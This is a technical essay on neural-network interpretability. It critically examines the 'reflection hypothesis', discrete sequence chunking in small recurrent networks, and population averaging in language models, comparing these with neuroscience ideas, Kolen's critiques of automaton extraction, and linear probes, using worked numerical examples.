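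The best argument for circuits is that they show how one state produces the next. A population plot can show that activity rotates without showing what causes the rotation, as the dispute over motor cortex illustrates. Many neurons also have quite specific roles. Grid cells, for example, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. The connections between brain regions are highly specific too, which would be odd if only aggregate activity mattered. Population codes are compatible with this view, because the connections of the neurons involved may explain how the codes work.

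The population view is most persuasive for properties that no single neuron has. In one experiment, monkeys had to remember two pictures while researchers recorded from their prefrontal cortex. On trials the monkeys got wrong, the activity varied in fewer independent ways than on trials they got right. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the neurons' responses that depended on combinations of conditions.

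A small example shows why such neurons are useful. Suppose neuron A signals one condition and neuron B another, and the animal must respond when exactly one of the two holds. The four possible states are the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the other two corners, so no weighted sum of A and B with a single threshold gives the right answer. A third neuron, C, that fires only when A and B are both active adds a dimension and makes the problem solvable. The sum A + B − 2C is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so a threshold of one half works. But the example hardly settles the argument, because it also describes a circuit with three neurons and weights of 1, 1 and −2.

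### What interpretability took from neuroscience

Sparse coding is the oldest of the ideas that interpretability took from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, penalising both the reconstruction error and the use of many patterns at once. The learned patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those the neurons respond to. The loss of a sparse autoencoder has the same two terms, with activation vectors in place of photographs. The autoencoder computes its coefficients in a single pass, whereas Olshausen and Field searched for the best ones for each patch.

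*NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists sparse methods among the neuroscientist's tools for studying both neural and artificial data. Olshausen and Field originally proposed sparse coding as a scheme the cortex might use, but researchers now use sparse autoencoders as tools for analyzing neural networks.

Representation engineering borrows the population view most explicitly. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) equated research on circuits in neural networks with the Sherringtonian view and set out to build a Hopfieldian alternative. They modelled their method for finding concepts on brain imaging. An analyst designs stimuli that vary in some concept, such as honesty, records the network's hidden states, and fits a linear model to them. They also used such methods to change behaviour. Making a model more honest raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering,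 by 18.1 percentage points.

Their argument against circuits is less convincing. They point out that networks of this kind often keep working when researchers remove whole layers, and say this is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a circuit with several parallel routes would also survive the loss of one route.

The idea borrowed from neuroscience also became simpler in use. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) describes a model's step-by-step reasoning as movement between representation spaces, but it keeps only the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) for each one, so each "space" is a line. That may be enough for steering a model, but it leaves out most of the geometry that made trajectories and manifolds interesting to neuroscientists.

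The chunking work draws on population coding more loosely. Wu and colleagues describe population averaging, which averages the hidden states at every occurrence of a labelled concept, as "akin to" extracting the response of neurons to a task, and cite Churchland and colleagues among others. They don't present the method as a translation of the earlier one. They name no precedent in neuroscience for unsupervised chunk discovery, so any resemblance to population analysis there doesn't show that the method was derived from it.

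*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) borrows from neuroscience as openly as representation engineering does, but from a different area, the maps that divide the brain into functional regions. Sun, Lu and colleagues extracted sparse-autoencoder features from language models and grouped those that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels". Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to a capability reduced the model's probability of a correct answer more than suppressing unrelated ones. They also compared faulty outputs with normal ones, following the logic of studies of brain damage.

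NeuroCogMap is therefore another documented borrowing from neuroscience, though not really another case of chunking. A parcel is a set of features with similar response profiles, whereas an activation chunk is a region that hidden states keep returning to. The number of parcels needs some caution because the best score fell near the top of the range Sun and colleagues tried, which was 10 to 300.

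### Averaging when there is no noise

A monkey's neurons respond a little differently each time it makes the same reach. A language model that processes the same prompt twice produces the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so the original reason for averaging over trials does not apply. When hidden states differ between one occurrence of "cheese" and another, the cause is the surrounding text, and the model may be using that difference to predict the next word. Churchland and colleagues discarded trials that were not nearly identical, whereas population averaging is designed to combine occurrences from different contexts.

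Averaging can still help isolate what the occurrences have in common. If the contexts vary enough, their separate effects should partly cancel and leave the contribution of the concept. Wu and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers, which guarantees that the average approaches the true mean as occurrences accumulate, but not that the true mean contains only the concept. Suppose one coordinate rises by 1 at the word "cheese" and by 0.5 in any sentence about food. If 90% of the sentences with "cheese" are about food, the average rise approaches 1.45. More sentences of the same kind won't remove the extra 0.45, but comparing "cheese" with other words in similar sentences would.

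The mean can also summarize a set of hidden states. It is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them, so it represents them well if they form one cluster. But if a coordinate is near +1 in half the contexts and near −1 in the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may blur states that distinguish contexts. Their method keeps only neurons that stay close to the average, so a strict tolerance would drop this coordinate. This avoids a misleading value but may also discard a neuron that distinguishes the two groups of contexts.

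Neuroscientists also have more limited access, typically recording a few hundred neurons from areas that contain hundreds of millions. They can still learn something about the overall geometry because, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes in connection with brain scans, random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. This supports conclusions about the shape of a trajectory but not about which neurons matter, and population averaging selects particular neurons.

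An analyst has every activation and weight of a language model, so there is no need to prefer populations because recordings are incomplete, or to give up on circuits because the wiring diagram is unknown. The remaining reason to study populations is the evidence that networks spread many of their concepts over many units. With this access, an analyst can also write an average back into the network and observe the effect, which is seldom possible with a whole population of neurons in a brain.

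## Recurring states in small recurrent networks and the reflection hypothesis

Wu and colleagues base their search for activation chunks on what they call the reflection hypothesis, the claim that a well-trained network's activity follows trajectories that mirror the structure of its training data. They first tested it on small recurrent networks that read artificial strings of letters. Because they had planted recurring "words" in the strings, they could check whether patterns in the hidden states matched those words.

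### What the hypothesis assumes

The argument is that data such as language contain recurring parts, and that a network trained to predict the data has hidden states that recur along with those parts. Because training produced these states, an analyst who finds them learns what the network has learned.

Language has recurring parts, and the artificial strings have them by design, but it is less obvious that a good predictor must have recurring states. Wu and colleagues point to research in which networks of different designs, sometimes trained on different data, arrived at similar representations. This suggests that regularities in the data shape what networks represent, but not that a network keeps returning to the same states. A network that has to predict B after A could be in a different state every time A appears, as long as its output layer ignores the differences. To predict well,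 a network only needs its states to differ when they require different outputs. Training therefore rewards it for separating those situations, and if its states also recur, something else may be responsible.

As worded, the hypothesis is only about trained networks, so it could be true even if untrained networks behaved the same way. In that case, finding recurring states would reveal little about learning. Showing that training produced these states requires a comparison with untrained networks.

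### From hidden states to strings

Discrete sequence chunking (DSC) is the extraction method for networks with few neurons. It first clusters each neuron's values separately and numbers the clusters. If a neuron's values bunch around −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, those clusters might be numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a value of 0.85 would become a 2. If three neurons all had these clusters, the hidden state (0.85, −0.7, 0.2) would become the string 201. The digits are only labels, so cluster 0 isn't necessarily closer to cluster 1 than to cluster 2.

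The sequence of hidden states is now a sequence of strings, and each distinct string becomes a one-state chunk in the vocabulary. DSC counts how often one chunk directly follows another and joins the most frequent pairs if they occur often enough. It then rereads the sequence with the larger vocabulary and repeats the process. A chunk built over several rounds represents several consecutive hidden states.

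The procedure resembles the hierarchical chunking model of human learning, but the group's pseudocode shows two differences. DSC selects pairs by frequency alone, without testing whether they occur more often than chance would predict. It also never merges the most common string, which the pseudocode calls the null state. Without this exception, long runs of background letters would produce many of the most frequent pairs.

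### The network with 12 neurons

The test network updates its 12 hidden neurons after each letter. An output layer then uses the current letter and the new hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next letter. Training used random stretches of 200 letters, with all 12 neurons starting at zero.

Wu and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of sequence. One repeated ABCD without interruption, another scattered ABCD among long runs of E, and the noisiest placed ABCD among random Es, Fs and Gs. For the noisiest sequence, they averaged the hidden states over every occurrence of ABCD, which gave a template of 12 neurons by four letters. They then slid the template along the recording and measured the mean squared difference between it and the activity at each point. Whenever ABCD appeared, the activity was so close to the template that a single threshold was enough to detect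 it.

They applied DSC to a network trained on ABCD among Es. The digits run from 0 to 4, so 12 neurons could produce 5¹², or about 244 million, strings. Only 16 appear in the look-up table that links strings to letters. A, B, C and D have one string each, and E has the other 12. Using the table, the researchers identified every letter the network had just read in the test data from its hidden state.

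Perfect decoding is less impressive than it sounds. The update rule from the beginning of this account can be split into a part for the letter and a part for the previous state:

$$h_n = W_x x_n + W_h h_{n-1} + b$$

The rule adds the current letter's contribution, $W_x x_n$, to the hidden state at the same step where the analyst tries to decode that letter. In this sequence, B also follows only A, C only B, and D only C, so each of these letters arrives in nearly the same context every time. Almost any weights would give each of them its own state. The network doesn't need the current letter in its hidden state for its current prediction, since the output layer reads that letter directly.

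Wu and colleagues suggest that E has 12 strings because the network creates extra states to distinguish Es in different contexts, but the strings point to a simpler possibility. The published table lists five strings for E, then those for A, B, C and D, then seven more for E, which looks like the order in which they first appeared. If it is, the last of the first five, 032010212204, is the state the network settles into after a run of Es. One can then compare other states with this one by counting the neurons that are in a different cluster.

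| Letter | String | Neurons that differ from the settled E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 221103343111 | 12 |
| B | 213211131132 | 11 |
| C | 144304324321 | 12 |
| D | 040322404444 | 10 |
| E | 300000000020 | 10 |
| E | 340432012022 | 10 |
| E | 440332412200 | 8 |
| E | 400040312200 | 6 |
| E | 402040312202 | 5 |
| E | 002040312202 | 4 |
| E | 032010212202 | 1 |
| E (settled) | 032010212204 | 0 |

The number of neurons that differ from the settled state never rises after the word ends. It also falls across the five strings before the word, from 9 to 6, 2, 1 and 0, as one would expect of a network that started from zeros and settled. Most of the E strings thus look like stages in the network's return to its settled state after a disturbance. They do distinguish Es by how recently the word occurred, but if the words arrive at random, that information doesn't help to predict the next letter.

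The slide back also affects which chunks DSC finds. D is always followed by the first of the seven later E strings, and if the words are far enough apart, that string is always followed by the second. Under the pseudocode's rules, these pairs are as eligible for merging as A and B. The chunk for ABCD could therefore end with several Es that are not part of any word.

### Hierarchical and overlapping words

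If activity mirrors data, data with more levels of structure should produce more chunks. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated vocabularies in rounds. They started from A, B, C and D and in each round joined two randomly chosen words to make a new one. One round might join A and C, and a later one might join AC and B. They built the training sequence by drawing from the vocabulary at random, with an 80% chance of an E at each draw. Networks trained on vocabularies from more rounds yielded more chunks, and longer chunks covered more of their trajectories.

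Another experiment used the words CDAB, AB and ABCD among Es. Because the words overlap, the same letters can call for different predictions. A follows CD in CDAB, but E follows it in ABCD. A network can tell the two apart only if its hidden state at D retains some information about what came before C.

The fuller paper by Wu and colleagues uses this example. In their first account of the experiment, they used AB instead and said that a trained network should predict E when AB stands alone but C when AB begins ABCD. No network that reads from left to right could do that, because in both cases it has seen only background letters followed by A and B, and the letters that differ come later. The best it can do is give E and C their correct probabilities. CD is a fair test because the letters that distinguish its two cases come before it.

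### Older work on clustering hidden states

Researchers have looked for structure in the states of small recurrent networks since the late 1980s. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate". The codes for the 29 words carried no information about meaning or grammar. After training, Elman averaged the hidden states for each word over all its contexts and grouped the averages by similarity. The broadest division was between nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into living things and objects, and the living things into people and other animals.

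In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that the result could be an artefact. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words. Nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, so their average hidden states will be alike, and Plate pointed out that this "could occur even without learning". Elman therefore also grouped all of the roughly 27,000 individual hidden states. Every occurrence of a word fell on that word's own branch, and the larger groups were the same as before.

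This check deals with averaging but not with learning. A network that adds a word's code to its hidden state will tend to group the occurrences of that word together even without training. In another experiment, Elman froze the trained network, replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and averaged the hidden states for it. Zog took the position among the other words that "man" had occupied. The network had learned nothing about zog, so this position must have come from the surrounding words and what the network had learned about them. Running an untrained network on the same sentences would have addressed Plate's point directly.

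Elman also found a sign of units that doesn't depend on comparing states. A smaller network read sentences letter by letter, without spaces, and predicted the next letter. Its error was high at the start of a word and fell as more of the word came in. Like the chess player's pause, this pattern comes from the system's performance, not from a similarity measure chosen by the analyst. It is also graded, as the pauses are. After "the", for instance, the network could not reliably predict whether the word was over or a "y" would follow.

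Other researchers connected hidden states to finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. Five states are enough for ABCD among Es, one for waiting and one for each letter. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's kind of network on strings generated by a finite automaton. The network could learn to recognise the valid strings perfectly. When they clustered its hidden states, the clusters reflected as much of the path through the automaton as mattered for prediction, not just the current letter.

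Several groups then tried to extract automata from trained networks. They clustered the hidden states, treated each cluster as one state of the automaton, and recorded which cluster followed which on each input. DSC is similar, but it clusters each neuron's values separately instead of clustering whole vectors, and it merges frequent sequences into longer chunks instead of keeping a table of transitions. The table can be more informative because it covers what happens after every input, including rare ones, and an analyst can run it as an automaton and compare its outputs with the network's.

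### States that recur without training

Whether training is responsible for recurring states depends on how quickly a network loses track of its past. Suppose that whenever two copies of a network read the same letter, the difference between their hidden states shrinks by at least a factor $r$, which is less than 1. If $h$ and $h'$ are the two states before the letter and $f$ is the update, this means

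$$\|f(h,x) - f(h',x)\| \le r\,\|h - h'\|$$

After a second shared letter, the difference is at most $r$ times what was left, or $r^2$ times the original, and so on. After $k$ shared letters,

$$\|h_{n} - h'_{n}\| \le r^k\,\|h_{n-k} - h'_{n-k}\|$$

With $r = 0.5$ and four letters, at most one sixteenth of the original difference remains. So whenever ABCD occurs, the network ends up in nearly the same state, whatever it read earlier. The derivation does not assume training, so any network that shrinks differences will have states that recur when its input recurs.

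Untrained networks often do shrink these differences. fairseq's *Tutorial* shows a common way to build a small recurrent network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The network joins the input to the previous hidden state and passes both through one linear layer. By default, PyTorch draws the layer's starting weights at random between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. For five letters and 12 neurons, $m$ is 17 and the limits are about ±0.24. The part of the layer that acts on the previous state then typically shrinks a difference to a little under half its size at each step, although differences in some directions shrink more slowly. The factor of 0.5 is therefore realistic for a network as small as the one Wu and colleagues used.

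The argument is particularly simple for the network's update rule as printed. Recurrent networks usually pass the new state through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The printed rule has no such function, and the accompanying description mentions only linear layers. The hidden state of such a network is a weighted sum of past letters plus a constant term. After $k$ shared letters, the difference between two states is exactly the original difference multiplied $k$ times by $W_h$. Adding a tanh would not weaken the argument, because its slope is never more than 1 and it can't increase the distance between two values. If $W_h$ alone shrinks every difference, the bound still holds with tanh.

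Suppose a network has one neuron and a two-letter alphabet, where A replaces the state $h$ with $h/3$ and B replaces it with $h/3 + 2/3$. If the state starts between 0 and 1, it will be between 0 and 1/3 after an A and between 2/3 and 1 after a B, so two clusters are enough to decode the last letter. Each cluster also splits according to the letter before that. For example, the state lies between 2/3 and 7/9 after AB, and between 8/9 and 1 after BB, so four clusters are enough to decode the last two letters. To an analyst, the states would seem to form a hierarchy of letters and letter pairs, even though the network has learned nothing and the letters may have come in random order.

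Mathematicians call a set of shrinking maps like these an iterated function system. John Kolen, a computer scientist who studied automaton extraction, used this connection in a 1994 paper, *Recurrent Networks: State Machines or Iterated Function Systems?*, to explain why the hidden states of recurrent networks form clusters. Each letter maps the whole space of states into a smaller region. These regions are the clusters, and the smaller regions within them correspond to longer recent histories. Elman had already noted that memory in these networks fades exponentially. The same shrinking causes this, because each new letter reduces the differences that earlier letters left between states.

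The growth in the number of chunks with hierarchical vocabularies may have a similar explanation. If a state mostly reflects the last three letters, a network will have roughly as many distinguishable states as there are three-letter endings in its input. For example, an input with the word ABCD among long runs of E has seven such endings (EEE, EEA, EAB, ABC, BCD, CDE and DEE). Including AB as a separate word adds ABE and BEE. More varied input should therefore produce more states even in a network with random weights, so an increase in trained networks is little evidence of learning unless it exceeds the increase in random ones.

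For the overlapping words, Wu and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones over ten runs. They used DSC to divide each network's trajectory into learned chunks, then counted the chunks. The trained networks' trajectories contained about as many chunks as the input, while the untrained networks' contained fewer. Wu and colleagues interpret the lower count as a sign that the untrained networks' activity was more regular. The trained networks had more distinct states and a larger vocabulary of chunks, even after the researchers removed rare chunks.

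The untrained networks also had recurring patterns, and these were more regular than those in the trained networks. This counts against using recurrence as a sign of learning, at least in small recurrent networks. It fits the view that states recur because the differences between them shrink, and that training mostly makes states more distinct.

Sparse autoencoders give a similar result in transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, under an automated procedure that describes features and scores the descriptions. The shrinking argument doesn't carry over directly, because a transformer doesn't compress its past into a single, repeatedly updated state. But a random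 transformer's activations still depend on the tokens it reads, and text is itself structured, so an analyst can find that structure in the activations even if the network has learned none of it.

### How the analyst's choices shape the states

When a network shrinks the differences between hidden states, the resulting clusters are stable but not necessarily learned. Kolen's earlier objection, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), concerned networks in which those differences grow. It relies on the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same only if they would lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together now, but they may later move apart.

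Kolen demonstrated this by starting a network with three hidden units from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another, all giving the same output. After seven steps some had crossed the boundary to the other output, and after 50 the points had spread over the whole region the network visits. An analyst who treated the starting points as one state would see it lead to different outputs for no apparent reason.

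The effect also appears in a rule that acts on a single number $x$, doubling it at each step and dropping the whole-number part. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into thirds labelled A, B and C. Both 0.1 and 0.2 are in A, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, still in A, while 0.2 moves to 0.4, in B. So the current label isn't always enough to predict the next one, even though the rule is completely predictable. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because any difference eventually becomes large.

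This part of the objection probably doesn't apply to the network Wu and colleagues describe. With a purely linear update, a growing difference would keep growing. If it increased by 10% per letter, it would be about 190 million times as large after a training stretch of 200 letters, and the network could hardly make sensible predictions.

Kolen's other argument does apply, since it concerns the regions themselves. Imagine a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who checks at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs such as rrrrr followed by lllll, whose lengths differ by at most one. A description that covers wheels of every speed has to match the two lengths, however long they are. No finite automaton can do that, so the description needs a context-free grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, there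 are three runs to match, and even a context-free grammar isn't enough, although the wheels haven't changed.

In DSC, the analyst makes this sort of choice when deciding how many clusters to give each neuron. The look-up table uses five labels for each of the 12 neurons. Because DSC fits the clusters to each neuron's own values, a neuron whose values hardly vary can get as many labels as one whose values vary a lot, and tiny variations can look like changes of state. The trained networks' chunk vocabularies were larger than the true vocabulary of words. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several chunks for the same word or that their method may have used too many clusters, but the number of chunks alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

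Kolen allowed for a use of extraction that escapes these objections. Someone who only wants a working automaton can train a network, extract the automaton, test it and throw the network away. How the network operates is then irrelevant. This doesn't help interpretability researchers, because they want to explain the network itself.

### What training adds

The best reply for the reflection hypothesis uses the separation of states as evidence instead of their recurrence. At the D in CDAB and the D in ABCD, the last two letters read are the same, so with $r = 0.5$ an untrained network keeps at most a quarter of the earlier difference between its states. If the clusters are coarse, both states may get the same string. Training favors separating them, since the network should predict A in one case and E in the other. If training adds such states, they reflect something the network learned about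 the data, which would explain why trained networks have more distinct states.

This seems right, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' finding that clusters reflected the path through the grammar supports it. But a higher count doesn't show that the added states are useful. Training may simply have made the effects of earlier letters fade more slowly. A disturbance falls below a tenth of its original size after four letters at $r = 0.5$, but only after 22 at $r = 0.9$. As it settles, a network can pass through many distinct strings, as appears to happen with the strings for E, without any of them improving its predictions.

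Better prediction also doesn't always require new states, because the output layer can amplify a small difference that was there from the start. Engineers use this in echo state networks, which leave the recurrent weights at random values and train only the output layer. If an untrained network's states at the two Ds differ by a quarter of their earlier gap, a trained output layer may be able to predict A after one D and E after the other.

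Kolen's definition of a state suggests a more direct test than counting strings. An analyst could merge all the strings that lead to the same predictions for every continuation and count how many remain. If ABCD arrives at random among the Es, the 12 strings for E should merge into one, since they should all lead to the same predictions. The states at the two Ds should stay separate. The analyst could also compare the trained networks with others trained for just as long on the same letters in shuffled order. The weights in those networks would have had as long to grow, but there would be no words to learn, so any extra separation between the two Ds in the original networks would be due to the words.

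Even this would show only that the hidden states differ where the predictions should differ. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these states, by overwriting them and checking whether the predictions changed.

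## Chunks found by averaging over a labelled concept, compared with probes

Discrete sequence chunking doesn't work for large models. A hidden state of LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and if even one falls into a different cluster, the whole state gets a different string, so hardly any string would recur. For models of this size, Wu and colleagues let the analyst supply the concept. In population averaging (PA), the analyst marks every occurrence of, say, "cheese" in a text, then looks for what the hidden states at those positions have in common. The labels can also mark something longer than a word, such as a step in a story.

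### How population averaging works

PA first averages the hidden states at the marked positions. If $V$ is the set of marked positions, $n$ is how many there are and $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, the average is

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in V} h_j$$

It then keeps only the neurons that stay within a tolerance $t$ of this average at every marked position:

$$C = \{\, i : |h_{i,j} - \bar h_i| \le t \ \text{ for every } j \in V \,\}$$

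Here $h_{i,j}$ is the value of neuron $i$ at position $j$. The average over the neurons in $C$ is the centre of the activation chunk, and the marked position farthest from this centre sets the radius:

$$\Delta = \max_{j \in V}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \in C} (h_{i,j} - \bar h_i)^2$$

To test a new hidden state, PA computes the same sum for it and assigns it to the chunk if the result is no larger than $\Delta$. $\Delta$ is a squared distance divided by $d$, the number of neurons in the whole layer, although the group calls it a radius. The division doesn't change which states pass, because it applies to both sides of the comparison, but it makes the radii of chunks with different numbers of neurons hard to compare.

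Finally, PA repeats these steps for 40 tolerances, starting at 2 and shrinking by 20% each time to about 0.0003. It chooses the tolerance that gives the best combination, on the training text, of true positive rate (the share of the concept's occurrences that PA detects) and false positive rate (the share of other positions that it wrongly accepts).

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and "cheese" occurs three times in the training text, with hidden states (2.0, 0.1, −1.0, 0.5), (2.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and (1.9, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5). The average is (2.0, 0.1, −0.27, 0.5). A tolerance of 0.15 excludes neuron 3, which differs from its average by up to 0.73. Neurons 2 and 4 are constant, and neuron 1 differs from its average by at most 0.1, so the largest squared distance is 0.01. Dividing this by four gives a radius of 0.0025.

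A "cake" state of (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.5) is 1.5 away from the centre on neuron 1. That gives 1.5²/4 = 0.56, far more than the radius, so PA correctly rejects it. But if "cheese" occurs again with the state (2.2, 0.1, 0, 0.5), the same calculation gives 0.01, which is four times the radius. PA therefore rejects the new "cheese" as well, even though it is much closer to the other "cheese" states than to "cake".

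### Constant neurons and specific neurons

PA selects neurons that are constant, whether or not they are specific to the concept. Neurons 2 and 4 have the same values for "cheese" and "cake", so they can't help tell the two apart, yet they pass the test more easily than neuron 1, the only neuron that does distinguish them.

The tolerance search is the only step that takes other words into account. By construction, PA accepts every training occurrence of the concept at every tolerance, because the farthest one sets the radius. The true positive rate on the training text is always 100%, and the search can only reduce false positives. In the example, the 40 tolerances lead to three different chunks:

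| Tolerance | Neurons kept | Radius | "Cake" state | New "cheese" state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0.82 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.134 | rejected | accepted |
| 0.66 to 0.11 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.0025 | rejected | rejected |
| 0.09 and below | 2, 4 | 0 | accepted | accepted |

If "cake" is the only other word in the training text, the search rules out the strictest tolerances, which would accept everything. But the other two chunks both score perfectly on the training text, and the published description doesn't explain how to break such a tie. Only the chunk with the loosest tolerance classifies the new "cheese" correctly. The neuron that varied most helps because it widens the radius.

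The search also adjusts only the tolerance. Lowering it removes the neurons that stray furthest first, so no setting keeps neuron 1 and drops the steadier neurons 2 and 4. This does no harm here because neurons 2 and 4 add nothing to the distance. It could matter in a real layer, where hundreds of uninformative neurons may each vary a little. Suppose 1,000 of the kept neurons fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the word is. One more fluctuates just as much, but around 2.0 for "cheese" and 1.5 for every other word. The fluctuations add about 10 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, while a wrong word adds only 0.25 through the informative neuron, so PA would accept most wrong words.

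By the same arithmetic, using many neurons helps when each one differs only slightly between words. If each of the 1,000 neurons shifts by just 0.05 for other words, no single neuron is much use, but together the shifts add 2.5 to the squared distance. PA would then reject nearly all wrong words.

More training text doesn't help PA in the way it helps most methods, because PA keeps a neuron only if it stays within the tolerance at every occurrence. A neuron that does so in 99% of cases has an 87% chance of being kept after 14 occurrences and almost no chance after 1,000. A single wrong label can also badly distort the result. If the analyst labels the "cake" state as "cheese" in the four-neuron example, the average of neuron 1 drops to about 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.15, PA then discards neuron 1 and keeps the two neurons that don't distinguish the words.

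A better rule would compare each neuron's variation within the concept with its variation over the whole text. This would remove neurons that are constant everywhere, and the analyst would have to use the words outside the concept for more than choosing one tolerance.

### Detecting words in language models

Wu and colleagues first tried PA on LLaMA-3-8B with the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". The training text is a passage of a little over 300 words praising all three. "Cheese" occurs 14 times as a separate word, "cake" 15 times and "cheesecake" 22 times. The test text is a similar passage that repeats some of the phrases, such as "a match made in heaven".

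PA detected all three words in every layer, with high true positive rates and low false positive rates, and did best in the earlier layers. The group suggests that later layers distinguish more between contexts, which makes the states for one word differ more. It plots the rates by layer but gives no table of numbers. The curves are also coarse. "Cheese", for example, occurs only 12 times in the test text, so each miss lowers the true positive rate by about eight percentage points.

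PA should miss some occurrences even when the training and test texts are alike. If its centre and neurons were chosen without using the 14 training occurrences, a new occurrence would be farther from the centre than all 14 about once in 15 times. PA actually fits both to those occurrences, so this should happen more often.

Whether a false positive rate is low enough depends on how common the word is. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the occurrences of a word and wrongly flags 1% of other positions. In the training passage, where about 4% of the words are "cheese", roughly four in five of its detections would be correct. In ordinary text with one "cheese" per 1,000 words, fewer than one in ten would be correct.

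Detection is usually perfect at layer 0. The group explains that this layer holds the token embeddings, which come from a fixed table with one vector per token, so every occurrence of the same token has an identical state. Later layers only add to this vector, so it would be surprising if their states contained no information about the current word. A text search could find every "cheese" without the network. Detecting the current word is therefore a useful check that PA works, but it shows little about what the model has learned.

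In their fuller paper, Wu and colleagues extended the test to T5-small, RWKV and Mamba. T5-small is a small transformer with separate parts for reading and writing text. RWKV is a large recurrent network, and Mamba is a state space model, a related type. PA found the words in these models too, so the result doesn't depend on one design. But all of them first turn each token into a fixed vector, and that vector is the simplest explanation for the result in every case.

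Past and upcoming words are a more interesting test, because the current token doesn't identify them. To look for a memory of "cheese", Wu and colleagues shifted the labels one or two tokens later and ran PA on the states there. To look for a prediction, they shifted the labels earlier. In LLaMA-3-8B, the chunks for a past word had far fewer neurons than those for the current word, and the chunks for an upcoming word had the fewest. They interpret this as a difference in how many neurons are responsible for each function.

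The neuron counts have a more ordinary explanation. At the position after "cheese", the current word may be "and", "can" or "plays", so most coordinates vary from one case to the next and fail the tolerance test. PA then keeps few neurons, however many carry information about "cheese". The prediction task is also easier than it looks, because six of the 15 occurrences of "cake" in the training passage and four of the 14 in the test passage come straight after "cheese and". A chunk for "cake comes next" could therefore partly be a chunk for "and" after "cheese".

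The group also applied PA to the 100 most frequent English words. They used an essay of about 1,000 words on human connection for training and one on making choices for testing. The training essay never uses "he" or "she", which are on most lists of the 100 most common words, so it can't have covered a standard list in full. PA generally did better on words with a specific meaning than on prepositions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network has many different states for a preposition, depending on its context, and say PA would fail in that case.

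This seems plausible, though other explanations fit too. A word like "of" gives the model little information about what comes next, so the model's state at "of" may depend more on the surrounding words than its state at "cheese" does. The cheese passages also share a topic, while prepositions appear in every kind of sentence.

### Differences of means and linear probes

Difference-in-means needs only one more step than PA's first one. The analyst averages the hidden states where the concept is present, averages those where it is absent, and subtracts:

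$$w = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

The score of a new state is its dot product with $w$, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. States that score above some threshold count as instances of the concept. In the four-neuron example, with "cake" as the only other word, $w$ is (1.5, 0, −0.27, 0). Neurons 2 and 4 get a weight of zero because they don't differ between the two words. The three training states for "cheese" score between 2.9 and 3.3, the new "cheese" that PA rejected scores 3.3, and "cake" scores 0.75. Any threshold between 0.75 and 2.9 therefore classifies all five states correctly.

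A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but it learns all the weights together. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe can adjust their weights for the overlap, while difference-in-means counts both in full.

PA accepts the states inside a ball around an average, whereas the other two methods accept everything on one side of a flat boundary. The ball is better for describing the states a network usually produces for a word. For example, a state of (10, 0.1, 0, 0.5) is unlike anything in the training text. PA rejects it, but difference-in-means gives it a score of 15 and ranks it as the most certain example of "cheese".

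The flat boundary is usually more efficient for detecting a concept because it ignores variation unrelated to the concept. In the example with 1,000 noisy neurons and one informative one, the best direction separates "cheese" from other words by five standard deviations, while the ball hardly separates them at all. When the difference is spread over all 1,000 neurons, PA does well, but the best direction does better, with a separation of about 16 standard deviations. This advantage shrinks when an analyst has very few examples from which to estimate the direction.

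PA can fail to identify a concept with several states even when a probe can. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, and "of" produces (3, −1) in one kind of context and (−1, 3) in another, equally often, while other words produce (0, 0). The average for "of" is (1, 1), and both coordinates always differ from it by 2, so PA has to keep both or neither. If it keeps both, the radius is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The same calculation puts the other words at (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from the average, which is within the radius, so PA accepts them as "of". A probe can tell them apart by adding the two coordinates, which gives 2 for "of" in either context and 0 for the other words.

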